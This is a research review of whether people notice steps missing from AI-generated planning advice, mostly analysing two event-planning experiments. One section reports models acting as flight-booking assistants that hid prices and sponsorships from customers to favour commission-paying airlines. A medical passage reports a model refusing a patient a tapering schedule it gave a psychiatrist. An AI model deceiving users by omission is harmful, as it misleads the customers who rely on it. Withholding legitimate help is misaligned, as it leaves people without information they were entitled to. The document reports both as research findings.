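# Do people notice missing steps in AI-generated everyday advice, and does it change how much they rely on it?

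## What is an omitted step, and how can an experiment tell whether anyone noticed it?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT often answer practical questions, such as how to organise a camping trip, an office open day or a dinner for friends, with a list of things to do. The list is usually in a sensible order and written in a confident tone. An omitted step is one that the task needs but the advice does not mention. Researchers study whether readers notice such gaps, and whether a gap changes how closely they follow the rest of the plan. They can remove a step, show people the plan and watch what they do, but it is hard to work out what that behaviour means.

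A plan for a dinner at home with close friends might cover the date, menu, shopping, cooking, table and music but never mention inviting anyone. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) used a similar plan in the event-planning experiments they report in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. They had GPT-4 write a dinner plan, then deleted the point about invitations.

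An error of commission is a mistake in what the advice includes, such as an instruction to roast a whole chicken for twenty minutes. A misordered step is correct but in the wrong place, such as sending the invitations after the food is on the table. Nuclear engineers make a similar distinction when they classify plant operators' mistakes. In *Errors of Commission in HRA* (human reliability analysis), He, Andersson and colleagues (2018) review the definitions and report that one established method, THERP, counts failing to perform a task as an omission and performing it incorrectly as a commission. Wrong order and wrong timing fall under commission.

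A missing step is not an omission if it is obvious, optional or unnecessary in the circumstances. A plan need not tell the host to open the door when the bell rings, because that is obvious, or to put out candles, because they are optional. If the friends settled the date among themselves last week, the host has nobody left to invite, so the same plan is complete without a step for inviting them.

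### Missing compared with what?

*Much Ado About Nothing* (Khemlani, Bello and colleagues, 2021) describes omissions as events that do not occur, and recounts the trouble philosophers have had with the idea, since a non-event seems to have no place or time. Experimenters face a practical version of this problem. A reader can point to a wrong roasting time in the plan but not to the missing invitations. The plan also doesn't mention hiring a band or insuring the crockery, and an absence counts as an omission only by some standard of what the plan should include.

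The standard for deciding that a step is missing can be a list from experts. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental health answers from language models, recommends clinically guided checklists. The standard can also be the model's own full answer. Colombatto and colleagues used this approach, in which the model writes a plan, the experimenter deletes a point, and that point counts as missing. A third option is to use what the task itself requires, such as what must happen for a dinner with friends to take place at all.

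The number of omissions depends on what the plan is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model wrote ten points and the experimenter deleted the one on invitations. The plan has one omission compared with the model's original answer. It might have seven compared with a caterer's twenty-item checklist, including a question about allergies that was never in the model's answer. It has one again compared with the bare requirements (guests, food, a place, a time).

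Deleting the point about music instead still creates one omission relative to the model's answer, but none relative to the bare requirements, and a participant who writes a plan without music has arguably missed nothing. In their second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues also removed the dinner plan's points on preparing the home and on music and ambiance. A low score for music should carry less weight than a low score for invitations.

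Some researchers grade omissions by severity. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) uses a scale on which a fully comprehensive response scores 1 and a fundamentally incomplete one scores 8 to 10. It counts missing caveats and alternative perspectives as omissions, as well as missing information that the user explicitly requested. A judge could put the dinner plan in the middle of that scale, because nine of its ten points are there, or near the severe end, because without the missing step nobody will come. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which sorts errors in AI answers about scholarly papers, fits the plan better because its major omissions include those that leave an answer "seemingly plausible but unusable in practice".

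### What three readers do with the same plan

Suppose an experimenter gives three people the dinner plan that leaves out invitations, and asks each to comment on it and then write their own plan. Ruth comments that the invitations are missing. Tom always starts a party by messaging his friends, so he types "text everyone" and copies the chatbot's list underneath, without noticing that the list lacked that step. Ines pastes in the chatbot's plan unchanged.

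| | Detection: says the step is missing | Restoration: own plan contains the step | Judged completeness: thinks the advice was complete | Reliance: follows the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Only if she also writes it in | No | Unknown until she writes her plan |
| Tom | No | Yes | Probably | Mostly |
| Ines | No | No | Unknown; she may not care | Entirely |

Detection means recognising that something is missing from the advice, and a participant shows it by saying so or by marking the gap. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) measured it fairly directly in a test of cognitive forcing functions, which are interface steps that make users think about an AI output before they can accept it. Participants wrote feedback on AI-written plans that contained various planted errors, and on the draft that came with each plan. The researchers then checked by hand whether the feedback identified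 the error. A method like this would correctly count Ruth, but not Tom, as having detected the missing step.

But asking for feedback changes the task. People who know that someone wants criticism look for faults, and these participants also knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus, an incentive that people planning a dinner rarely have. Readers may also report missing steps in plans that are complete. If 60 of 100 readers say that something is missing from the incomplete plan, and 55 of 100 say so about a complete one (invented numbers again), very few have detected the omission. Ghosh and colleagues included two tasks without errors, so they could see how often people objected to plans that were fine.

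The restoration rate is the share of removed steps that participants include in their own plans. Colombatto and colleagues call it "response verification", which implies that the participant was checking the advice. They had GPT-4 read each finished plan and check whether it explicitly mentioned the deleted step. Tom passes that test although he verified nothing. Ines fails it, as does a host who doesn't write down invitations because they take them for granted. The researchers infer from low restoration rates that participants did not realise anything was missing, which may well be true, but they did not ask participants whether they had noticed.

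Judged completeness is how complete, ready or sufficient a person believes a plan to be. It can be measured with a rating, as when Ghosh and colleagues asked how ready the AI's plan and draft were, from 1 to 5. Omission neglect is psychologists' term for the tendency to judge from the information given without allowing for what is missing. A reader who does this would rate the dinner plan highly. Calibration is the extent to which a person's confidence tracks the actual quality of the work. If Ines feels as sure of a plan that leaves out the guests as of one that includes them, her confidence is badly calibrated.

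Reliance is how far a person's final plan or decision follows the advice. Overreliance is following the advice where it is wrong or incomplete. Ruth could notice the missing step and still use all nine remaining points, perhaps rightly, so heavy reliance alone is not overreliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its review of earlier studies, with separate columns for skepticism, verification and reliance. Ghosh and colleagues, however, scored participants as overreliant when their written feedback accepted a faulty plan, so failing to detect a fault and overrelying are nearly the same thing in their data.

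### Two groups that the experiment needs

Suppose 100 people see the dinner plan without invitations, and 40 of them include invitations in their own plans. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The experimenter can conclude little from this result without the unaided baseline, which is how often people who saw no advice include the same step. The result alone doesn't show that 40 people noticed the gap and 60 did not.

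| Unaided people who include invitations | People with the incomplete plan who include them | What the difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | On average, the advice made no difference to this step |
| 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | The advice led many people to leave out a step they would have thought of alone |
| 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 | Something in the advice brought the step to mind |

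The restoration rate is the same in all three rows, but the conclusions are very different. The experiment also has to assign people at random to get the advice or not. If people choose for themselves, those who turn it down may be experienced hosts who would have remembered the invitations anyway, which would make the baseline too high. Colombatto and colleagues let people choose in one experiment and assigned them at random in the other.

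A sound baseline shows how the advice changed people's final plans, but not how many people noticed the missing step. Suppose the middle row is the true one, and the advice halved the number of people who wrote down invitations. People who left them out may have taken the plan as complete, seen the gap and not bothered to fill it, or stopped thinking for themselves as soon as a plan appeared, whatever was in it.

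To show that the gap changed how much people relied on the advice, an experiment must also compare readers of an incomplete plan with readers of a complete one. Suppose readers of the incomplete plan use 70% of its nine points. If readers of the full ten-point plan also use 70% of those nine points, the gap had no visible effect on reliance. If they use 90%, the gap made people rely less on the rest of the advice. Without the complete-plan group, the experiment couldn't distinguish between these two cases. The comparison should include only the nine points that both plans share, since the tenth could change the percentage by itself.

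Few experiments include both a group that works without advice and a group that gets complete advice. Colombatto and colleagues had people work without advice but gave nobody a complete version. Ghosh and colleagues included error-free plans but had no unaided group, and their sound and faulty plans were for different writing tasks, so the tasks may explain any difference between the plans. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), every participant received one chatbot response that kept to the user's constraints and two that each broke a single constraint, which allows comparisons within each person. This design helps with the question of reliance, but a broken constraint isn't always an omitted step, since recommending a restaurant that is over budget also breaks one.

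### How researchers measure reliance

Most measures of reliance come from experiments with much simpler advice than a plan. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces them to the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. When the advice is a single answer, the judge can accept or reject it, and the researcher can calculate the agreement fraction, which is how often the final decision matches the advice. This can overstate reliance, because a host who already wanted to serve fish will agree with a chatbot that recommends fish without relying on it.

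*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore pairs the agreement fraction with the switch fraction, which is how often people adopt advice they initially disagreed with. Say the host faces ten choices about the dinner. She and the chatbot agree on six from the start, and she switches to the chatbot's choice on one of the other four. Her agreement fraction is 7 out of 10, and her switch fraction is 1 out of 4. To calculate the switch fraction, researchers have to record her choices before she sees the advice and again afterward. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, this two-stage procedure has become standard in recent studies.

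For numerical answers researchers can measure the shift towards the advice, known as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the host first thinks three bottles of wine will do, the chatbot recommends seven, and she buys five, the weight is (5 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 0.5, because she moved halfway from her first estimate to the chatbot's recommendation.

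A dinner plan is neither a yes-or-no answer nor a number. People take some of it, reword some and drop the rest, so Colombatto and colleagues measured reliance by text similarity, comparing the advice with the participant's finished plan. Their measure is cosine similarity. It treats each text as a list of numbers, called a vector, and calculates how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

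cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The top half multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The bottom half multiplies the vectors' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the simplest version each entry counts how often a word occurs. With the words in the order *cook, dinner, set, table, invite, friends*, two very short plans look like this:

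- Advice: "cook dinner, set table" = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0)
- Participant: "cook dinner, invite friends" = (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1)

Two words match, so the numerator is 2. Each vector has length √4 = 2, so the similarity is 2 / (2 × 2) = 0.5. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. Vectors can also come from a language model that represents meaning as numbers, and those for "ask some people over" and "invite friends" would be similar. Colombatto and colleagues do not report which kind of vector they used.

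The similarity measure has three limitations for studying missing steps. Word counts ignore order, so a plan that puts the invitations last scores 1 against a plan with the same words that puts them third. Two strangers who both write about cooking and tables will share some words even if neither has seen any advice, so similarity, like restoration, needs to be compared with unaided plans. The measure also barely changes when a reader adds the missing step. Suppose the advice consists of 100 different words, and a reader pastes all of it and adds a five-word line about inviting people. Her similarity to the advice is 100 / (√100 × √105), or about 0.98, compared with 1 for Ines, who added nothing.

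## How often does AI advice leave out something that matters?

Colombatto and colleagues deliberately deleted steps from the plans in their experiments, so their results can't show how often chatbots leave out steps on their own. If chatbots rarely do, it matters little whether readers notice.

### What people ask chatbots to plan

How-to advice accounts for about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations, according to usage figures that Chang, Lo and colleagues cite in *How2Everything* (2026). It ranks fourth among 23 categories, behind requests for specific information, editing and tutoring. Health, fitness and self-care add 5.7% and cooking adds 0.9%, while trips and parties have no category of their own.

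Wang and Liu (2025), in *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, observed 14 people as each planned a long-term project with ChatGPT, and interviewed them about it. The projects included two weeks in Japan, a trip to Yellowstone, a birthday party, a fitness routine and getting into filmmaking. Participants rarely stopped at the first answer. Of the 89 prompts they sent, 11 asked for a plan, 24 asked for more detail and 15 looked up or checked information. They probably sent some of the follow-up prompts because a researcher was present and offered templates, one of which asked for more detail.

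Many participants found the plans too general. One complained that ChatGPT "never asks me how many people" are going, which would change the whole plan. Another was due to arrive at night and got a schedule that assumed a daytime arrival. The traveller to Japan had to tell ChatGPT to ask more questions before it produced a useful itinerary. These complaints confirm that real plans have gaps, but we can't use interviews to estimate how often, because people can only complain about the gaps they notice.

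### How-to instructions and consumer questions

Chang and colleagues come closest to measuring how often everyday AI advice leaves out something that matters. They collected how-to procedures from web pages on 14 topics, including food, travel and hobbies, and set aside 7,000 as a test. A model receives a goal, a list of resources and the number of steps to write, and writes one short sentence for each step. A second model compares the result with the procedure from the web page and looks for a "critical failure", a fault serious enough to stop someone reaching the goal. Omissions count, but so do unnecessary actions, contradictions and severe vagueness.

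GPT-5 had a critical failure in 32% of its procedures, Claude Opus 4.5 in 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 44%. One model's instructions for selling a share in a jointly owned apartment went straight from notifying the co-owners to signing the transfer, skipping the 30 days the co-owners have to decide whether to buy the share. A recipe for glazed nuts left out the cooking times and whether the lid should be on.

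The scores count omissions together with other failures, so GPT-5's rate of critical omissions is at most 32% by this judge's count, and the true rate could be much lower. The judge can also be wrong. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 80.5% of 200 examples, and the annotators needed training. In early trials, many either flagged every difference from the web page or missed obvious failures because the text read smoothly. Limiting each step to one sentence may also raise the failure rate, since a chatbot normally has more room.

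Newer models seem to do somewhat better. Chang and colleagues tested two generations of Olmo, a family of open models, at the same two sizes. From the older generation to the newer, the share of procedures without a critical failure rose from 27% to 30% for the smaller model and from 41% to 43% for the larger one, so size made more difference than generation. *VerifyLLM* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters left out 10 or 11 necessary actions per robot task plan, but these are far smaller than the models behind popular chatbots. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all date from 2025 and have successors, which may well have lower failure rates.

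There does not seem to be a good published estimate of how often AI advice on ordinary household planning leaves out a step. Even the how-to test is a poor fit for this kind of planning, because Chang and colleagues excluded tasks whose steps can go in any order. A lot of the work for a dinner party can be done in any order, such as choosing the music and the menu.

Consumer tests use questions closer to those people ask, but they don't count omissions. In September 2025 Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Experts rated the answers on qualities such as accuracy and usefulness, and The Independent reported that all six tools gave some incomplete advice. UKTN (2025), a technology news site, describes one gap, a failure to mention that some legal and financial rules differ between parts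 of the UK. Ashfords lists overall scores of 71% for Perplexity, 64% for ChatGPT and 55% for Meta AI. These scores combine several qualities, so ChatGPT's 64% does not mean that 36% of its answers had something missing.

### Medical advice

Medical researchers count omissions separately. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, and three physicians rated how appropriate each one was and how much harm could follow from taking it or leaving it out. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

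The current version of the study, with tests from 2026, covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, answers contained an error that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. For comparison, doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

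The standard for completeness was strict. The automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it but didn't state it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. A doctor might fill such gaps without thinking, but a patient asking the same question might not.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 medical scenarios, many of them written as questions from patients. It scored harm from omissions on a scale of 0 to 4 and harm from wrong statements on a scale of 0 to 3. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.79 for omissions and 0.16 for wrong statements, and Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.28 and 0.60. In most of the scenarios, safety training would make a model more likely to withhold something, so the scores are weak evidence about health questions in general.

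The same study gives a reason to treat any omission rate with caution, because the rate can depend on how replies are graded. Gringras had two AI graders score the same replies under different instructions. The first, Claude Opus 4.6, found a harmful omission in 551 replies. The second, Gemini 3 Flash, found one in 74 of those 551. The second grader's rules were lenient towards a reply that refused to help but referred the patient to someone who could. Two physicians who used those rules agreed with the grader about as well as they agreed with each other, so errors in applying them don't explain the gap.

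### Why a step goes missing

AI advice sometimes leaves out something that matters because the user didn't mention a relevant circumstance. A host who doesn't mention that one guest is vegetarian will probably get a menu without a vegetarian dish. The consumer group Which? found that chatbots tended to give information for the United States unless users said they were in the UK.

*REI-Bench* (2025) measured how vague wording affects task plans for robots. GPT-4o-mini left out an object in 7.1% of cases when instructions named the objects explicitly, and in 46.2% when they referred to the objects only indirectly. The overall error rate rose less, from 55.0% to 75.7%, because other errors became rarer. Giving more detail doesn't fully solve the problem, since Wang and Liu found that ChatGPT often ignored constraints people had already given it.

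A model may also shorten its answer. In the NOHARM study, Wu and colleagues asked models for complete recommendations in either 200 or 500 words. The general-purpose models scored better than they did without such a prompt, so they were evidently capable of better answers than they gave by default.

The how-to test provides weaker evidence on length. Chang and colleagues found that, for GPT-5, each additional step a task required cut the odds of a procedure without a critical failure by about 15%. At that rate, the odds for a ten-step task are less than half those for a five-step task (0.846⁵ ≈ 0.43). Longer answers to the same task also scored higher. But the researchers could raise scores by rewriting a procedure in more words while trying to add no information, so part of that advantage comes from the judge's preference for longer text.

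In other cases the model doesn't treat the step as necessary. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025) tests models on planning missions in a simulated world of doors, keys and blocked paths. The models generally interpreted long missions correctly and put their steps in a workable order, but they left out actions such as opening doors and clearing the way. One mission was to pick up a green key after opening a red door and going to a blue one. GPT-5.4's plan included opening the red door, which the instruction mentioned, but not the other doors on the route. A dinner plan could leave out invitations in the same way, because people who ask for help with a dinner don't usually list what has to happen first.

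Caution also causes omissions, at least in medicine. Gringras wrote 22 pairs of scenarios in which a patient and a doctor ask about the same problem, and examined eight of the pairs action by action. In those eight, the models covered 68.9% of the actions that safety training discourages if the asker was a patient, and 82.0% if the asker was a doctor. For other actions, the figures were almost equal, at 71.2% and 72.9%. The two versions of a question also differed in wording and some details, so the asker's profession may not explain the whole gap.

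In one pair of requests, a patient who was running out of the sedative alprazolam asked for a schedule for coming off it safely. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to give the patient one in all five replies, but gave one to a psychiatrist all five times. It told the patient that it would not provide a schedule, so the patient at least knew what was missing, whereas someone who gets a dinner plan without invitations is not told that anything was left out.

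### Leaving things out for a sponsor

A company that runs a chatbot may profit when the advice leaves something out. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this incentive with 23 models acting as flight-booking assistants. The researchers used the system prompt, an operator's standing instructions to a chatbot, to ask each model to favour certain airlines that paid the company commission. They picked these sponsors at random for each trial and made their flights much more expensive than the alternatives.

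In the part of the study that bears on omissions, a customer asked to book a flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. The model could simply book it, or it could also bring up a sponsor's flight. When it did bring one up, it concealed the price 21% of the time on average, and the fact that the airline was a sponsor 65% of the time. The rates for individual models varied with the customer's apparent wealth and with whether the model reasoned before answering:

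| Model | Concealed the price | Concealed the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83–99% | 84–91% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0–9% | 81–99% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 74–97% | 30–54% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0% | 95–100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 65–74% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0% | 35–38% |

The newer GPT and Claude models almost always gave the price but were no better at disclosing the sponsorship, and Claude 4.5 Opus was much worse at this than its small predecessor. The researchers found no false statements about the flights in any reply, so a customer who checked every stated fact would have found no errors.

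It is debatable whether this is deliberate, since a model might leave out the sponsorship because the customer didn't ask about it. The rates also depend on the setup. GPT-4o concealed the sponsorship in 29% to 56% of cases in this experiment, depending on the condition, but in 71% of trials in a follow-up, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026).

Popular chatbots don't necessarily carry advertising in this form. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT may show ads below its answers to some users, Claude has none, and Google can place ads above, below or, in some markets, within its AI search summaries. An ad below an answer is different from an instruction to the model to favour a sponsor. The experiment more closely resembles a travel site that runs its own booking assistant and earns commission on sales.

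## Do people notice when a step has been removed?

In the two event-planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues, people who saw a plan with steps missing were less likely to include those steps in their own plans than people who saw no plan. The researchers concluded that participants had not checked the advice thoroughly and did not realise anything was missing. The claim about checking is fairly well supported, but the claim that participants didn't notice the gaps is a guess, though a reasonable one.

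The researchers mainly studied how people's confidence in themselves and in AI affects their use of AI advice, and how the advice then changes that confidence. They registered their main analyses before collecting data, but they describe the analysis of missing steps as secondary in the first experiment (Study 1) and exploratory in the second (Study 2). This makes a chance finding more likely than it would be for a registered test.

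### The task

The researchers recruited US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and chose them to match the US population by age and gender. Two hundred people completed Study 1 in early 2024, and 300 completed Study 2 between August and October. The average age was about 47 in both studies.

Each participant planned four events in random order by listing the steps they would take to organise each one. The events were a one-day team-building retreat for staff at a school, an office open house to attract job candidates, a weekend camping trip with a couple of friends, and a dinner at home for close friends.

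In Study 1, participants saw an empty text box on the left of the screen and an offer of information from a generative AI system on the right. Those who accepted the offer submitted a ready-made question and waited two seconds while the screen showed the word "Generating". They then saw a plan that GPT-4 had written before the experiment.

Participants could not edit the question or ask another one, so everyone who got advice on an event received the same content. This kept differences in prompting skill from affecting the results, but it also removed the easiest way to fill a gap, which is to ask the chatbot for more, as Wang and Liu's participants usually did.

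The instructions told participants that they could use the advice as much or as little as they liked, and warned, "GenAI systems can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), respondents consistently gave low marks to vague warnings such as "AI can make mistakes". A disliked warning might still work, but this one directs readers to the information in front of them, and someone could check every line of the camping plan without thinking of transport.

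Participants could also win $10 for the most complete plan for each event. This showed them that completeness mattered but gave them little reason to work harder. With 200 people competing, the average participant could expect to win about five cents per event.

The researchers deleted one point from each plan in Study 1 and two more in Study 2:

| Event | Removed in both studies | Also removed in Study 2 |
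|---|---|---|
| School staff retreat | Catering and refreshments | Budget; logistics and transport |
| Recruitment open house | Presentations | Preparing the workspace; involving employees |
| Camping trip | Transport | Reserving a campsite; preparing meals |
| Dinner party | Invitations | Preparing the home; music and ambiance |

The researchers call all of these steps critical, but an open house could go perfectly well without a presentation.

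### How often people put the missing steps in

In Study 1, participants could choose whether to get the advice, and they asked for it on 81% of events. Of the 200 participants, 126 asked every time and 16 never did. People who had turned the advice down included the deleted step in 30.46% of their plans, compared with 15.22% for people who had taken it.

In Study 2, the researchers randomly assigned 146 people to get advice and 154 to plan all four events alone. The advice group saw a plan for their second and third events, and planned the first and fourth alone. On the second and third events, people with advice included 17.92% of the deleted steps, and people without advice included 24.68%.

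| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who got advice | Those who asked for it | A randomly chosen group |
| Restoration without advice | 30.46% (46 of 151 plans) | 24.68% (228 of 924 steps) |
| Restoration with advice | 15.22% (98 of 644 plans) | 17.92% (157 of 876 steps) |
| Absolute difference | 15.2 percentage points | 6.8 percentage points |
| Relative difference | 50% lower | 27% lower |

Colombatto and colleagues report percentages but not counts, so the counts and differences in the table were calculated for this report. In Study 2, 154 people each planned two events with three deleted steps per event, so they had 924 chances to include a deleted step (154 × 2 × 3). The same calculation for the advice group gives 876. In Study 1, the 200 participants produced 795 usable plans, and 81% of those is 644.

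The published test results provide a check. The researchers used a chi-square test, which measures whether two proportions differ by more than chance would normally produce. For two groups it can be written, with a standard correction for small counts, as:

χ² = N(|ad − bc| − N/2)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here a and b are the numbers of steps that people without advice included and left out, c and d are the same counts for people with advice, and N is the total. In Study 2, a = 228, b = 696, c = 157, d = 719 and N = 1,800. The formula gives 11.80 for Study 2 and 18.16 for Study 1, which both match the figures the researchers report.

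In Study 2, each plan given as advice had three steps removed. People without advice included an average of 0.74 of those three steps in their plans, and people with advice included 0.54. The advice therefore led people to include about one fewer of the removed steps for every five plans.

The chi-square test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats all 1,800 chances as independent, when each participant supplied six of them. Someone who writes very short plans will tend to miss all six. The researchers also ran a regression, which estimated that advice lowered restoration by about 7 percentage points (p = .009). An approximate 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published result, runs from 2 to 12 points. So the advice probably did make people leave steps out, but the effect could be quite small.

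### Why the random assignment matters

Study 1 has the more striking result. Participants who took the advice restored the missing step half as often as those who turned it down. But participants chose whether to take the advice, and those who turned it down were more confident in their own planning, so the study can't show that the advice caused the difference.

The people who declined advice in Study 1 may not have been better planners, though. GPT-4 also scored how much of a fuller model answer each plan covered. Their plans covered 27.39% of it, while those of people randomly denied advice in Study 2 covered 43.50%. Some of those who declined may have wanted to finish quickly. If so, the comparison in Study 1 could understate the harm from the advice. We can't tell the direction of the bias, which is a good reason to rely on Study 2.

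Because Study 2 used random assignment, its two groups should have differed only by chance before the advice appeared. The 6.8-point difference is therefore the best available estimate of the advice's effect. The difference was larger in Study 1, but self-selection may not fully explain why, because Study 2 also measured two more steps per event, and those steps may have been easier or harder to remember.

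Study 2 compared getting incomplete advice with getting no advice. Nobody saw the full plans, so the study doesn't show the effect of deleting the steps. People who copied a full plan would have included invitations automatically, so the deletions probably changed the final plans by much more than 6.8 points, though the experiments didn't measure how much.

### What people gained from the advice

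Overall, people wrote more complete plans when they had advice. In Study 1, plans written with advice covered 55.02% of the model answer, compared with 27.39% for plans written without it. In Study 2, the figures were 55.50% and 43.50%. GPT-4 measured coverage by comparing each plan with the model answer step by step, rating the similarity of each pair of steps from 0 to 5, and counting the steps that scored above 3.

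The gain in Study 2 was 12 percentage points. On a list of 20 steps, the length of the example camping plan in the researchers' scoring template, that is 2.4 extra steps, compared with a loss of 0.2 of the deleted ones. By a simple count, people were far better off with the incomplete advice than with none. But this count weights every step equally, so a dinner plan that gained two details and lost the invitations would score as an improvement, even though the dinner would have no guests.

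The completeness scores may also make the advice look better than it was. Participants often copied GPT-4's text, and Colombatto and colleagues think this is probably why advised plans scored so well. If GPT-4 also wrote the model answer, a copied plan would match it closely even if an unaided plan were just as useful. For example, a host who writes "get everyone round, order curry, buy beer" may score poorly despite having a workable plan.

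Other research suggests some caution about using a language model to judge completeness. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether models could tell complete answers to patients' medical questions from incomplete ones. The models scored between 0.49 and 0.66 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one example, a clinician and a model both called an answer incomplete but named entirely different omissions. GPT-4's task in the event-planning experiments was easier because the researchers gave it a list to compare each plan with.

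### Who asked for advice, and who copied it

In Study 1, people were more likely to ask for advice if they had more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. They rated both on a scale of 1 to 7 before each event, and the researchers converted the ratings to standard deviations, a measure of spread around the average. The odds of asking were about five times higher with each standard deviation of added confidence in the AI (e^1.64 ≈ 5.2) and about 80% lower with each standard deviation of added self-confidence (e^−1.68 ≈ 0.19).

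Confidence was much less strongly related to how closely people followed the advice once they had it. Cosine similarity was only 0.03 lower for each standard deviation increase in self-confidence, and 0.02 higher for each standard deviation increase in confidence in the AI. People who used AI more often in daily life followed the advice slightly more closely, but they were no more likely to ask for it. Age, education and employment made no clear difference to either.

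Many people followed the advice very closely. In Study 1, 53% of advised plans had a similarity above 0.80, compared with 5% of plans by people who had declined advice. In Study 2, the figures were 25% and 1%. The low figures for unaided plans show that two people planning the same dinner don't often produce such similar texts by chance.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that copying was more common in Study 1 because people who choose to ask for advice are more willing to hand over the whole task. That is probably only part of the explanation. Suppose 19% of the advice group in Study 2 would have declined advice if they could, and none of them copied it. If the other 81% had copied as often as people did in Study 1, about 43% of the plans would have been above 0.80, but only 25% were. Copying may also have been less common in Study 2 because everyone had to write their first plan alone,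 which may have got them into the habit of writing their own, and because the advice left out more.

Copying could account for nearly all of the drop in restoration. As a rough calculation, assume that everyone with a similarity above 0.80 pasted the advice and added nothing, and that everyone else remembered the deleted steps as often as people without advice did:

- Study 1: 47% of 30.46% is 14.3%. The actual figure was 15.2%.
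- Study 2: 75% of 24.68% is 18.5%. The actual figure was 17.9%.

The match could be a coincidence. The cut-off of 0.80 is arbitrary, some people above it must have added something, and in Study 1 the people who declined advice were not a random group. But if the assumptions are roughly right, some people copied the plan without restoring the missing step and the rest did about as well as they would have alone, rather than everyone becoming a little more forgetful. The data are public, so someone could test this by comparing how often people restored the step in copied and uncopied plans.

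### Did the advice make people more confident?

After each event, participants rated their confidence in the AI again. In Study 2, people who had seen the advice ended up more confident than people who had not, whereas we might expect confidence to fall if they had spotted serious gaps. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations for someone with average confidence at the start (p < .001), and larger for people who began with doubts, at about 0.38 for someone one standard deviation below the average.

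This comparison is between a real plan and an imagined one. People in the other group had no advice to rate, so the researchers asked them to imagine that they had used the AI and give their best guess. A fluent plan with three missing steps may have been better than people expected, and a full plan might have raised their confidence further.

The researchers also conclude, including in the paper's summary, that advice raised people's confidence in themselves, but the evidence for this is much weaker. In Study 2, self-confidence after the task did not differ overall between the two groups (p = .999). The researchers base their claim on a difference in slopes, which describe how closely people's confidence after the task tracked their confidence before it.

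Without advice, the slope was 0.79, so someone who started one standard deviation above average ended up 0.79 above it. With advice, the slope was 0.68. The two lines cross at the average, so the effect of the advice on self-confidence is approximately:

effect = (0.68 − 0.79) × starting confidence = −0.11 × starting confidence

By this estimate, the advice raised self-confidence by 0.11 for planners who started one standard deviation below average in confidence, lowered it by 0.11 for those who started one standard deviation above, and had no effect on those who started at the average. In a later analysis that combined the two studies, the average self-confidence after the task was 0.00 in both groups of Study 2.

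Even the difference in slopes is uncertain. Its p value is .042, just under the usual threshold of .05. The researchers had checked the results after 200 participants, found them inconclusive and recruited another 100. They had registered this plan in advance, but an extra look at the data still increases the chance of a false positive unless the test corrects for it.

In Study 1, by contrast, people who declined advice gained more confidence in themselves than people who took it. They may have been pleased to find they could manage alone, or wanted to justify their choice. Neither study found good evidence that seeing advice had a lasting effect. By the fourth event in Study 2, which everyone planned alone, the two groups did not differ clearly in their confidence in themselves or in the AI.

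Other experiments have found clearer signs of inflated confidence. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), people who used AI on logic problems became overconfident about how well they had done. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* reports that students became more confident after using ChatGPT even when some of its advice was wrong. But those tasks had right answers, and the students received wrong advice rather than incomplete advice, so neither result supports the claim about self-confidence in Study 2.

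### Did confident people write better plans?

People might cope with incomplete advice if they could at least tell when their own plan was poor. The two studies had different results on whether advice interferes with this. In Study 1, among people who took advice, those who were more confident in themselves wrote slightly less complete plans. Colombatto and colleagues take this as a sign that AI advice disrupts calibration. They also say that people who declined advice had some insight into their own performance, but the slope relating confidence to completeness in that group could easily be zero (95% interval −1.82 to 6.00).

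The result in Study 1 could have a less worrying explanation. Confident people followed the advice a little less closely, and because the advice was so detailed, anyone who rewrote it in their own words would tend to lose points on completeness, whether or not the plan got worse.

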